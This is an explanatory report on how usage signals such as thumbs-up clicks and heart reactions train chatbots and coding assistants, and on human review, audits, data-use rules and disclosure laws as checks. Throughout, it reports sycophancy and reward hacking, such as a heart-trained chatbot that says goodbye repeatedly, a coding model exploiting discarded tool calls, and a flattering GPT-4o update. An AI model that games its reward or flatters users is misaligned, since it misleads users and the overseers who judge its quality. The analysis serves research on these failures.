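# Human evaluation and independent audits of AI systems trained on usage data

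## How usage data becomes a training signal, and how it can mislead

Companies that run chatbots, coding assistants and search engines record how people use them: which answers they mark with a thumbs-up, which suggested lines of code they keep, and whether they return the next day. Such a measurement is a usage-derived signal when a company uses it to train or judge a system. It costs little and comes from the product's users, in quantities that no team of paid reviewers could match. But it can rise while the product gets worse. Researchers and developers have therefore proposed checks that do not depend on clicks: people who judge the system's answers under instructions, outside bodies that examine the system, and rules on which usage data may enter training. Whether those checks help depends on how the signal goes wrong.

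### From a click to a changed model

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit over a carpet stain. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. It answers that he may not. She is pleased and clicks the thumbs-up, and the company logs the question, the answer and the click.

When a user clicks to rate an answer, she gives explicit feedback. If she instead copies the answer into an email or returns the next day with another question, the company can infer her approval from her behaviour, which is implicit feedback. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful because nearly every user leaves some, but it is harder to interpret.

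To train on such records the company turns them into labels, typically 1 for approval and 0 for everything else. The zeros cause trouble, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, explain. They write the record of a copied answer as

Y = Y* × T

where Y is what the log shows (1 for a copy), Y* is whether the user liked the answer, and T is whether she acts on her opinion at all. A copy appears only when both are 1. Say that 80% of users like an answer and 5% of those copy it. Then 4% of users leave a copy and 96% leave nothing, and of that silent 96% about four in five were satisfied. A company that labelled every uncopied answer as bad would be wrong most of the time. It would also be wrong unevenly, because people copy a good factual answer into their notes but rarely copy a chatty reply, however much they enjoyed it. Wang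 and colleagues propose a correction that estimates liking and acting separately. The correction removes the bias only if those estimates are right, and they tested it on existing rating datasets in which they had simulated the missing clicks.

The labelled records then train a reward model, which predicts the rating from a question and an answer. If it predicts the tenant's thumbs-up with probability p, its error on that record is −log p, which is small when p is near 1 and very large when p is near 0. Training lowers the average error over all the records. The company needs the reward model because the next stage will produce many new answers that nobody has rated.

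OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a procedure in which developers give a language model a prompt, let it write responses, score each response, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The developers look for the model settings that give the highest average predicted reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. They rarely rely on one score. OpenAI combines several, and the weight it gives each one affects how the model behaves. During training, developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, and pick one as a candidate for release.

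Before releasing the new version, the company can run an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares their behaviour. If users of the new version click the thumbs-up more often, it looks like an improvement, even though no one has checked its answers against the law on deposits at any stage.

### One signal, two jobs

A thumbs-up can serve both as a training target, which developers adjust the model to produce, and as a measure of whether the adjustment worked. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that some applications feed their users' choices into training and others use them only to compare models. Doing both is fairly common. OpenAI used thumbs data as one of the training rewards for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o and as one of the measures in the update's A/B test. The company withdrew the update within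 days because it flattered users.

When a system is trained and judged on the same signal, a higher score cannot show that the system improved. In the tenant's example, 80% of users are satisfied and 5% of those click, so the click rate is 4%. Suppose it rises to 4.8% after training. Satisfaction may have risen to 96%, with satisfied users clicking as readily as before. It may have stayed at 80%, with 6% of satisfied users clicking because the answers have become warmer. Or it may have fallen to 60%, with 8% of the users who are still satisfied clicking because the answers charm them so much. Reinforcement learning raises the product of satisfaction and clicks per satisfied user by whichever route is easiest, and the A/B test measures that same product.

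The test can still show that the reward model predicted clicks poorly, for instance if live users ignore answers that it scored highly, but it can't show whether clicks reflect quality. When a model raises its reward by exploiting how the reward is computed, without doing the task better, this is usually called reward hacking. This report uses a broader term, metric-driven regression, for any loss of quality caused by training towards, or selecting on, a metric that went up.

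Some developers think live users offer protection against this. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues train the coding model in the editor Cursor on its users' responses. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, they argue that people with real work to do are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must make the model better. The second claim is true, but it applies only if the reward does capture what users want, and more data from the same users will not settle whether it does.

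"Improve" could mean something other than more clicks. For the tenant, it could mean that the answer is correct in her jurisdiction, that she completes her task (presumably getting the deposit back), or that she is better off some months later, which she might not be if a confident answer led her into a dispute she then lost. For everyone else, it should mean that the new version does no harm that the old one did not, such as helping landlords forge an inventory. OpenAI's own list of what it tries to reward is similar. It includes correctness, helpfulness, safety and conformity with its written rules for the model, and "do users like them" is only one entry.

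Users can be less satisfied with a more accurate model. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different standing instructions and randomly assigned about 400 people, across two studies, to discuss policy questions with it or to get its feedback on emails they had written. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong or alternative answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions. Participants rated the more accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying. The quality of the finished emails, as graded by a language model, did not differ detectably. A company that chose between the versions by satisfaction alone would have dropped the more accurate one.

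Responses that users approve of can even be harmful. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read public chat logs and found that users tended to praise a model when it complied with requests it should have refused. They also report that training a model simply to repeat what users praised and avoid what they criticised can make it worse.

### Where clicks and quality part

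Few users rate their conversations, and those who do are not typical. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), a paper on implicit feedback, cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that these are mostly delighted or annoyed users, with the annoyed overrepresented. Their default assumption is that 7% of satisfied users and 17.5% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. At those rates, if 800 of 1,000 conversations satisfied the user, the company would collect 56 thumbs-up and 35 thumbs-down, and its dashboard would show 62% approval when the true figure was 80%.

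The company also cannot tell from the counts alone how large the error is. It would get the same 56 and 35 if only half the conversations had gone well and satisfied users clicked more often than dissatisfied ones (11.2% against 7%). With two observed numbers and three unknowns, the company needs outside knowledge of how its users click, or people to judge a sample of conversations. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployment in which raw feedback suggested 34% quality and the corrected estimate was 83%. Those figures come from an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote, and the pair's own experiments use simulated feedback, so the gap is better read as an illustration than as typical. A constant bias would matter less for comparing two versions than for grading one, but an update can change who clicks and therefore change the bias.

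Users also reward agreement. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In the experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than the alternative. Researchers disagree about how much of this preference passes into trained models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) says the evidence that preference training strengthens sycophancy is mostly observational. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured three families of open models stage by stage and found that the stages that trained on preferences added little or no sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices and found that people favoured validating answers only somewhat, with many ties, and often by the largest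 margin where agreement was appropriate.

This evidence rules out the simple claim that every thumbs-up teaches flattery, though live clicks may still teach it, since they differ from curated preference data. Naveed and Fain's ratings suggest a narrower worry, because the version of their model that put accuracy first lost approval. Their deliberately flattering versions scored no better than the unmodified model, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark.

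Surface features are also associated with approval. Lambert lists an answer's opening words, length and formatting among the influences on people's choices. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) found that chatbot messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. People like to end a pleasant conversation with a heart, so a reward model trained on this data is likely to score goodbyes highly.

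Finally, users often cannot see errors. The tenant asked because she did not know the law, so she would struggle to notice that the chatbot got it wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that both people and the models trained on their preferences sometimes choose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. This seems the most serious problem because a statistician can, at least in principle, reweight a skewed sample or adjust for length, but cannot recover knowledge that the user never had.

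### Worse results, better numbers: the Bing fault

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes the best-known case, which predates chatbots. During an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing, a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. By comparison, Bing (2013) reported that unintended 1% shifts in revenue were not uncommon in experiments. The bug also improved the measures Bing's top executives used to track progress, which were Bing's share of all search queries and revenue per search.

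People searched again when they did not find what they wanted, and they clicked on advertisements because these looked relatively good beside bad results. Kohavi and colleagues expected both gains to be temporary, much as a shop that raises its prices earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better measure they split the total into parts:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

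A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. A user who has ten sessions a month and makes two queries in each makes 20 queries a month. If poor results push her to an average of 2.2 queries per session, her total rises 10% to 22, even though she visits the site no more often.

The number of users can't be used to judge an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many go into each group. Queries per session should fall if people find things faster, but they also fall when people give up, so the team wanted that number lower only where users had completed their task. The team chose sessions per user as the key measure to increase, reasoning that satisfied people come back. It counted higher revenue as a gain only if measures such as sessions per user did not suffer. A guardrail metric is a measure used in this way, which a new version must not worsen by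 more than a set margin, whatever it gains elsewhere.

The new measure was an improvement, but it rests on the team's openly stated assumption that better service brings in more users over time. A controlled experiment cannot test that, since the number of users in each group is fixed at the start. Sessions per user is also still derived from usage. Coming back is decent evidence of satisfaction with a search engine, where people want to get an answer and leave, but weaker evidence for a chatbot, which people may revisit because it agrees with them.

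The bug was an accident, and Bing used these numbers only to measure success, not to train the search engine. People could see that the results were terrible and recognised that this contradicted the numbers. An automatic process that adjusted search results to raise queries and revenue would have kept the bug.

### Three safeguards and their targets

Rules that govern which usage data may be used for training apply earliest and are meant to exclude bad signals before a model learns from them, such as hearts that only mark the end of a conversation or praise for answering a request that the system should have refused.

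Human evaluation is a planned review in which people judge a system's outputs under stated instructions, separate from the clicks of ordinary users. It is meant to catch answers that pleased the user but were wrong or bad for her. In the tenant's case, the reviewer would be someone who knows housing law and has time to check the answer. One common method is the side-by-side comparison, where a reviewer sees two systems' answers to the same prompt, without knowing which system wrote which, and picks the better one. A language model that does this work in place of a person is called a model judge.

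In an independent audit, a body that the developer does not control examines the system against stated criteria and reports the result. The audit is meant to catch errors in the developer's own checking, such as a failure that no internal test covered or a reviewer's warning that managers overrode because the click data looked good.

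## Setting rules for which usage data may feed training

Before a company trains on a user's thumbs-up, it has to decide whether it may use the conversation at all and, if so, what the click should count as. Companies write rules on this partly to protect users, who type addresses, diagnoses and their employers' code into these products. They also want to keep clicks that mean something other than "this was a good answer" from distorting the training data.

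Protecting users' privacy can conflict with collecting representative data. When users opt out of training, the company loses their data, and the people who opt out are probably not a random sample. A housing lawyer who pastes in her clients' letters has more reason to opt out than a student looking for a recipe, and she is also far more likely to notice when the chatbot misstates the law. If enough people like her opt out, the remaining clicks on legal answers will come mostly from people who can't tell whether the answers are right. The policies discussed below contain no figures on who opts out, so outsiders cannot work out how large this effect is.

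### A thumbs-up from someone who opted out

Suppose the tenant had switched training off before she asked about her deposit, and then clicked the thumbs-up. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may then train on the entire conversation, including whatever she typed about her landlord ten messages earlier. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a similar exception. Its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists feedback through the thumbs buttons as a ground for training separate from the user's choice to share her chats. According to its *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years.

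GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on its coding assistant, Copilot, as interaction data. It does not use interaction data for training if the user has opted out.

| Company | Individual users | Business customers | Thumbs click after an opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Uses content unless the user opts out | Uses nothing unless the organisation opts in | May use the entire conversation |
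| Anthropic | Uses chats if the user allows it | Uses nothing by default, but a thumbs click may admit chats | May use the entire conversation |
| GitHub (Copilot) | Uses interaction data unless the user opts out | Uses nothing from Business and Enterprise plans | Leaves it out with the user's other interaction data |

The exception for rated conversations is defensible as a matter of consent, since the user chose to send feedback, although she may not have realised that it covered the whole conversation. However, the exception makes the feedback harder to interpret. A company with this rule collects thumbs ratings from all users, but it collects implicit feedback, such as whether someone copied an answer, only from users who left training on. If the two signals disagree about a new version, the cause may be a difference between the two groups of users rather than anything in the answers.

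### What the rules have to settle

A developer first has to choose the products and users whose data it will accept. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train on data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans. According to heise online's *Only with opt-out*, it excluded business customers, along with students and teachers who get the Pro plan free. These exclusions probably tilt the data away from beginners and large corporate codebases. GitHub also trains on data from Microsoft employees and reports that this raised the rate at which programmers accepted suggestions in several languages. This is some evidence that usage data helps, though acceptance rates are themselves derived from usage. Without an eligibility rule, the mix of users changes whenever the company changes its plans or prices, and the developer cannot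 tell whose habits the model has learned.

The developer also has to define which events are positive, which are negative and which are missing. GitHub's list of what it may collect includes outputs that a user "accepted or modified". A programmer who accepts a suggestion and then rewrites half of it has both approved and corrected it. Without a rule, one engineer might label that record 1 and another 0, and the reward model would learn from both. Discarding awkward events can be worse than mislabelling them. Cursor discarded broken tool calls, meaning malformed requests to run a program, and this gave its model a way to avoid penalties.

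Filters can reverse what the data shows, even though they seem like the safest of these rules because they only remove data. In an invented example, a chatbot company suspects that many clicks in very short conversations are accidental, so it drops every rating from conversations that ended after one exchange. It starts with 1,000 ratings of direct answers and 1,000 of chatty ones. Users who got a good direct answer usually leave at once, so the filter removes 800 of their 900 thumbs-up. Users who enjoyed a chatty answer tend to stay, so it removes only 200 of their 800. Dissatisfied users in both groups mostly stay to complain, so their ratings remain. Approval of direct answers therefore falls from 90% to about 50%, while approval of chatty answers falls only from 80% to about 75%.

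| Invented numbers | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, before the filter | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Chatty answers, before the filter | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Direct answers, after the filter | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Chatty answers, after the filter | 600 | 160 | 79% |

Users preferred the direct answers, but a reward model trained on the filtered records would learn to score the chatty ones higher, even though the filter doesn't select for style and applies equally to every conversation. The company could catch this by comparing approval for each kind of answer before and after filtering, and by having someone read a sample of what the filter removed.

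Privacy filters carry the same risk. Anthropic uses tools to filter or obfuscate sensitive data, and users have good reason to want this. But if a filter drops whole conversations because they contain personal details, it will drop many about health, debt and housing, where a wrong answer harms the user most.

One person, or several acting together, may also be able to sway the result. Suppose a company has 100,000 ratings, of which 1,000 concern housing, and 20 landlords have each clicked 30 times on answers that favour landlords (these numbers are also invented). Their 600 clicks are only 0.6% of all ratings, too few to notice, but 60% of the ratings on housing. A limit of three ratings per user on any topic would cut their share to 60 out of 460, or 13%. The limit would not stop someone who opens 200 accounts, so the company would also have to look for bursts of similar clicks from new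 accounts.

Any per-user limit depends on knowing which clicks came from the same person. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects the user if someone misuses the data, but it makes a per-user limit harder to apply. The company could count each user's clicks before removing the ID, or replace the ID with a random code, though the code would protect privacy less. Its published policies leave open whether it does either.

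Developers have to keep some data out of training so that they can test the model on it. It is better to set aside all of a user's conversations than single ones. A tenant, for example, may ask about her deposit five times in a week, in much the same words. If four of those conversations go into training and the fifth into the test, the model can do well on the fifth because it has learned the other four. The developer has to choose the test users before training starts and keep their data out of later rounds too, or the test gets easier with each update and the model appears to improve. Developers have to keep test and training data separate even when they have permission to use the data for both. Business customers who choose to share data with OpenAI, for instance, allow it to be used for both evaluating and training models.

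Control over the weights matters as much as control over the data. Suppose a reward combines q, a score for correctness, with t, a predicted thumbs-up:

reward = (1 − w) × q + w × t

Suppose training favours the answer with the highest weighted average of accuracy and user approval. Answer A scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while answer B scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has 10% of the weight, A wins by 0.77 to 0.72. If it has 30%, B wins by 0.76 to 0.71. Changing the weight is enough to make training favour the less accurate answer, even with the same data and labels. The company therefore needs a rule on who may add a signal or change a weight, and that person should have to give a written reason. Otherwise, a team whose success depends on engagement can increase the weight of the engagement signal, and the people responsible for accuracy may only find out after release.

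Finally, the developer needs a record of which clicks produced which labels under which version of the filter, which reward model was trained on those labels, and which checkpoints that reward model was used to train. A company that noticed, as Meta's researchers did, that users send many hearts only to say goodbye could stop collecting them. But without this record, neither the company nor an outside auditor could tell which models had already learned from those hearts, and the company could not train a replacement without them.

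The best record for tracing a fault keeps everything, which conflicts with deleting users' data. Anthropic tells users that they can request deletion of their personal data but that acting on such requests for training datasets is complex. A good record makes deletion easier because it shows where the data went, but it also gives the company another copy to delete.

### GitHub's pull requests

A GitHub model from before the 2026 policy change shows how much the choice of training events matters. Copilot's next edit suggestions feature predicts a programmer's next change and offers to make it. In *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training*, GitHub explains that it trained the first version on internal pull requests, which are bundles of changes that programmers submit for colleagues to review. Pull requests seemed a sensible choice because they consist of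 edits.

In internal testing, the model was overcautious. It tended not to change unfinished code or the line the user was typing, and it often did nothing. It performed worse than a language model with no special training for the task.

GitHub describes four limitations of pull requests as training data. They show the finished change but not the intermediate steps, do not record the order in which the programmer made her edits, and leave out abandoned attempts. They also contain almost no examples where the right action was to leave the code alone.

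The last of these does not explain the caution, and on its own should have made the model too eager. The other three fit better, because a model trained only on code as people submit it for review has little basis for handling a half-written line. GitHub does not separate the four, so this is a guess.

The team then recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers. A smaller set of carefully chosen recordings produced better models than a larger, less curated one, and the model trained on this data was the first to beat the untuned models. GitHub later added reinforcement learning, with a large language model judging the suggested edits. It also used model judges to filter out ambiguous examples.

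Users then complained of the opposite problem, too many suggestions. GitHub added more examples where the right action was no edit and raised the threshold for showing a suggestion. In the A/B test of its May release, the new version showed suggestions 18.8% less often than the previous one, and the acceptance rate rose by 23.2%. If GitHub counts acceptance per suggestion shown, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.812 × 1.232 ≈ 1.00) while being interrupted less often.

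This is GitHub's account of its own product, and it gives no figures for the failed version and does not describe the internal test. But GitHub has little reason to invent a failure, and the case is useful because nobody had clicked anything misleading. The pull requests accurately recorded good work by competent people, but at the wrong moment, and GitHub learned this because people tried the model before it shipped.

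### What developers must disclose

Outsiders see very little of these choices. The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model there to publish a summary of its training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The developer answers yes or no on whether it trained the model on people's interactions with it and whether it trained on data from its other products. If it answers yes, it describes those products in general terms and ticks a box for text, images, audio or video.

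The Commission calls this "minimal information" and does not ask developers in what proportions they mix their sources. The form's section on data processing covers the removal of illegal content but expressly excludes the selection of data to make a model more capable. A developer could therefore apply the filter that favoured chatty answers without having to mention it.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is an example of a completed form. The company answers yes to both questions. It names the thumbs and feedback buttons, chats and coding sessions, and adds that it may use data from its employees' use of internal versions. An outsider can therefore tell that thumbs feedback and staff use may have contributed to this model's training, but not how many clicks the company used, what it filtered out or how much weight it gave each click. It is also unclear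 where the human preferences came from. Anthropic lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the contents, but under other sources, where the Commission's form has a place for labels from people the developer commissions, it mentions only physical texts.

The form is also a poor way to track changes in training. A developer must update its summary when it trains a model further on data that changes the summary's contents, normally every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Raising the weight on thumbs ratings from 0.1 to 0.3 adds no data, so it would not by itself require an update. If the rule had been in force in April 2025, OpenAI could probably have added its thumbs reward to GPT-4o without changing either answer, since it already trained on users' conversations. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies its description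 of the data to every later release in that model's lifecycle.

Compliance started slowly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That month, the AI Accountability Lab reported that it had assessed 39 summaries and that 20 were still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). The lab, where two of the January authors work, has suggested that the user-data section could also cover why a developer uses the data. That would be an improvement if the answers distinguished training on clicks from merely counting them.

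California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, is broader on paper. Developers must publish documentation on twelve points, including the sources of their datasets, the types of labels, whether the data includes personal information, and any cleaning and its purpose. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, they must do so before each release or substantial modification, which includes retraining that materially changes how a system performs. A developer that disclosed everything required would have to say that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as labels and why it filtered them. Even then, readers might not be able to tell which data it had kept out of training, because the law defines training to include testing and validation.

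The published answers are incomplete. The statute requires only a "high-level summary" and does not define how much detail that means, as the law firm Goodwin points out in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). The firm found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a specific dataset. xAI, another developer, has sued to overturn the law, arguing in part that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

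OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long. It states that users provide some of the data, that they can opt out, and that the company processes its datasets with "a variety of techniques". It does not mention ratings or explain what happens when a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down.

Anthropic's document is longer. Johnston reports in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that it lists human preference data as one of four types and refers to "opted-in user contributions". Few readers would guess from that phrase that clicking thumbs up or thumbs down can count as opting in, even for a user who has opted out. Johnston also thinks the company's figure of "billions of tokens" (the word fragments in which developers measure text) is far too low. On the European form for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic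 had to choose one of three ranges and ticked more than 10 trillion. Developers seem to give better answers when they have to choose from fixed options than when they are asked to summarise.

A user can learn more about which data may be used for training from the companies' own data-use policies than from either law's disclosures, including whether her plan is included and how a click affects her opt-out. But the policies describe what a company may do, and she cannot find out whether it trained a particular model on her conversation.

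### Reward Reports

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gilbert and colleagues proposed a document to cover what these disclosures leave out, in which a developer would report what its system optimises. The template starts with the system's owner, a contact, and the start and end dates of the optimisation. The developer then states the goal and planning horizon, and explains the advantage of training on data in this way over using a fixed model or hand-written rules.

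The company would have to explain why it retrains the tenant's chatbot on clicks, and whether it is trying to please her today or leave her better off in six months. The dates would also show when the company began using thumbs ratings as a reward, which neither answer on the European form would reveal.

A companion paper on policy, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), places the proposal beside two established kinds of document, model cards, which describe a trained model, and datasheets, which describe a dataset. The paper argues that any machine-learning task consists of data, a model and an objective, and the reports would document the objective. AB 2013 and the European summary both cover the data. The paper calls for developers to write the reports in advance, while people affected by a system can still argue about its objective.

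A Reward Report would still be the developer's own statement of what it meant to reward. A company could write in good faith that it rewards helpful answers while its reward model gives high scores to replies that say goodbye. Someone would have to compare the stated goal with the scores, and trace the scores back to users' clicks, to discover the mismatch.

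## Testing a usage signal before relying on it

A developer can look for such a mismatch before the signal shapes a released product. It first checks whether the signal correlates with an outcome that matters, such as whether users get correct answers. Researchers disagree about how much user feedback is noise, so this check may end the project early. If the signal passes, the developer trains a reward model to predict it and tests the model on conversations that took place after all those in the training data. It then trains several versions of the system that differ only in the weight given to the signal, and compares them on measures that are not derived from the signal, such as accuracy or reviewers' preferences.

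In an ablation, researchers train the same system with and without one ingredient to see what effect it has. They need ablations because most updates change many things at once. If a company adds a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the same month as new training examples, and accuracy falls, it can't tell which change caused the drop.

### Meta's test of heart reactions

Han and colleagues describe most of this procedure in their study of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one.

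The researchers tested whether hearts, thumbs-up clicks or thumbs-down clicks best predicted retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. They adjusted for how much each person used it on the first day. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

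This is weak support for using hearts as a signal. People who already like the chatbot are more likely both to send hearts and to come back, so getting more hearts may not improve retention. The link is also small. If the ratio counts hearts per message, raising hearts by 28% from a base of 0.1% adds only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused retention at the estimated rate, that would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. Retention is itself a usage measure, so this check could not show whether correct answers got more hearts.

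Meta then trained a reward model on a million messages, raising the share with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough positive examples. In tests on conversations from after its training data, the model scored a message with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. Its scores were almost unrelated to message length. However, it sometimes scored proper refusals too low, because users seldom send a heart when the chatbot declines a request. Filtering the data barely helped, so Meta kept the flawed examples and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

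To test whether the reward model could forecast live behaviour, the researchers took ten versions of the chatbot's language model, none trained directly to earn hearts, and ran each on the same 10,000 prompts. They then compared each version's average predicted score with the change in hearts when Meta had tested that version on users. The correlation was 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval, given ten versions, of roughly 0.80 to 0.99, so the reward model could evidently forecast hearts.

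But both sides of that comparison are based on hearts. If users gave hearts purely for cheerfulness, a reward model that had learned to recognise cheerfulness would predict each version's heart rate just as well, even if every version gave the tenant the wrong law on deposits. Meta's reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the researchers expected it to help only with tone and style. To show that hearts track quality, they would have needed a different measure on one side, such as the share of each version's answers that experts judged correct.

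The 0.95 also comes from versions that nobody had trained to score well on this reward model. Once developers train a system to raise the predicted score, the training favours answers that the reward model overrates, and developers cannot judge from its past accuracy how serious those errors will be.

### Three weights on one signal

Han and colleagues next trained three versions of the chatbot, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in what they called the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. They then randomly assigned each user to one of the three versions.

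| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 | How Meta found the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live heart reactions | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% | A/B test |
| Predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 | Reward model, on fixed prompts |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 | Reward model trained on annotators' choices |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% | Test on a set of safety prompts |
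| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% | Reading responses, then counting |
| Follow-up questions | Baseline | About half | About half | Counting questions at the end of responses |

On the A/B test alone, the aggressive version was the best of the three. The researchers found the goodbyes by reading the responses. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye and kept saying it in every later reply. The paper reports no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, but "bye" nearly tripled there too. In one example from that version, a user greets the chatbot, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day.

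The goodbyes explain little of the gain. Even with users twice as likely to heart a message containing "bye", raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% should add only about 2% to the total number of hearts, and Meta measured a 28% increase. Most of the rest probably came from the more positive tone that the researchers also noticed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Banning the word "bye" would have removed the most obvious sign of the change but left nearly all of it in place.

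Meta reports that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. If Meta had added 10 to every score, the same fall of 0.25 points would be about 2%. The gap is more informative, since Meta trained the helpfulness model with a method that turns a gap of d between two answers into a probability that annotators prefer the better one:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

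A gap of 0.25 gives 56%, and a gap of 0.07, the moderate version's loss, gives 52%. These figures are rough because the averages leave out differences between prompts, but they suggest a real and fairly small decline. They also come from a model that Meta used as a reward during training, so they are not an independent check. The paper reports no side-by-side comparison by human reviewers.

It is also unclear whether hearts caused the decline directly. Meta kept the helpfulness weight at 0.7 while adding weight on hearts, so helpfulness's share of the total fell from 70% to 64% and then to 54%. The researchers say that more training effort on hearts left less for helpfulness. A fourth version with a weight of 0.3 on something neutral instead of hearts would have separated the harm done by hearts from the harm of giving helpfulness a smaller share.

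The live figure can also rise just because conversations get shorter, since Meta counted hearts per message. Suppose users send a total of 10 hearts in 1,000 conversations of ten messages, mostly at the end of a conversation. The rate is 0.1% of messages. If a new version ends conversations after eight messages and users still send 10 hearts, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%. These numbers are invented, and the paper does not give conversation lengths. But both heart-trained versions tended to close conversations, so Meta should also have reported hearts per user or per conversation.

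Users may also change what they ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can raise its score by steering people towards easier requests, without answering any given request better. Testing on a fixed set of prompts rules this out. On Meta's fixed prompts, the predicted heart score rose by 18% and 33%, so the gain did not come entirely from changes in users' behaviour. However, this test used the same reward model that was used to train the versions.

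### Checking the 9.7% gain

Meta's test assumed a million prompts per version. At a rate of 0.1%, the baseline would receive 1,000 hearts and the moderate version 1,097. For events this rare, the standard error of the difference between two counts is about the square root of their sum:

z = (1,097 − 1,000) / √(1,097 + 1,000) ≈ 97 / 45.8 ≈ 2.1

The p-value is about 0.03, meaning that if both versions earned hearts at the same rate, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time.

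However, the calculation treats every prompt as independent, while Meta randomised users. Someone who sends one heart is more likely to send another, so two prompts from the same user carry less information than two from different users. If each user sends m prompts and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 11 prompts per user and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.5. The standard error rises from 45.8 to 56.1, z falls to about 1.7, and p rises to about 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

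The paper gives neither the number of prompts per user nor the correlation, so the true p-value could be above or below 0.05. Meta could have avoided the problem by estimating the error from differences between users. The evidence for the 28% gain is much stronger, because its z is about 5.9 and would still be 4.8 after the same correction.

### Choosing answers with a signal

Another Meta team later decided against training directly on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' choices. The team also built reward models to predict users' heart and thumb reactions, and whether a user would write again within ten minutes.

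There were several reasons to keep thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks out of reinforcement learning. Users often left a clarifying question unrated and rated the final answer, so the reward model trained on these clicks scored wordy answers above useful questions. Like hearts, thumbs-up clicks tended to come at the end of conversations. The ratio of positive to negative clicks varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict clicks from the activity alone. The model trained on thumbs clicks also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

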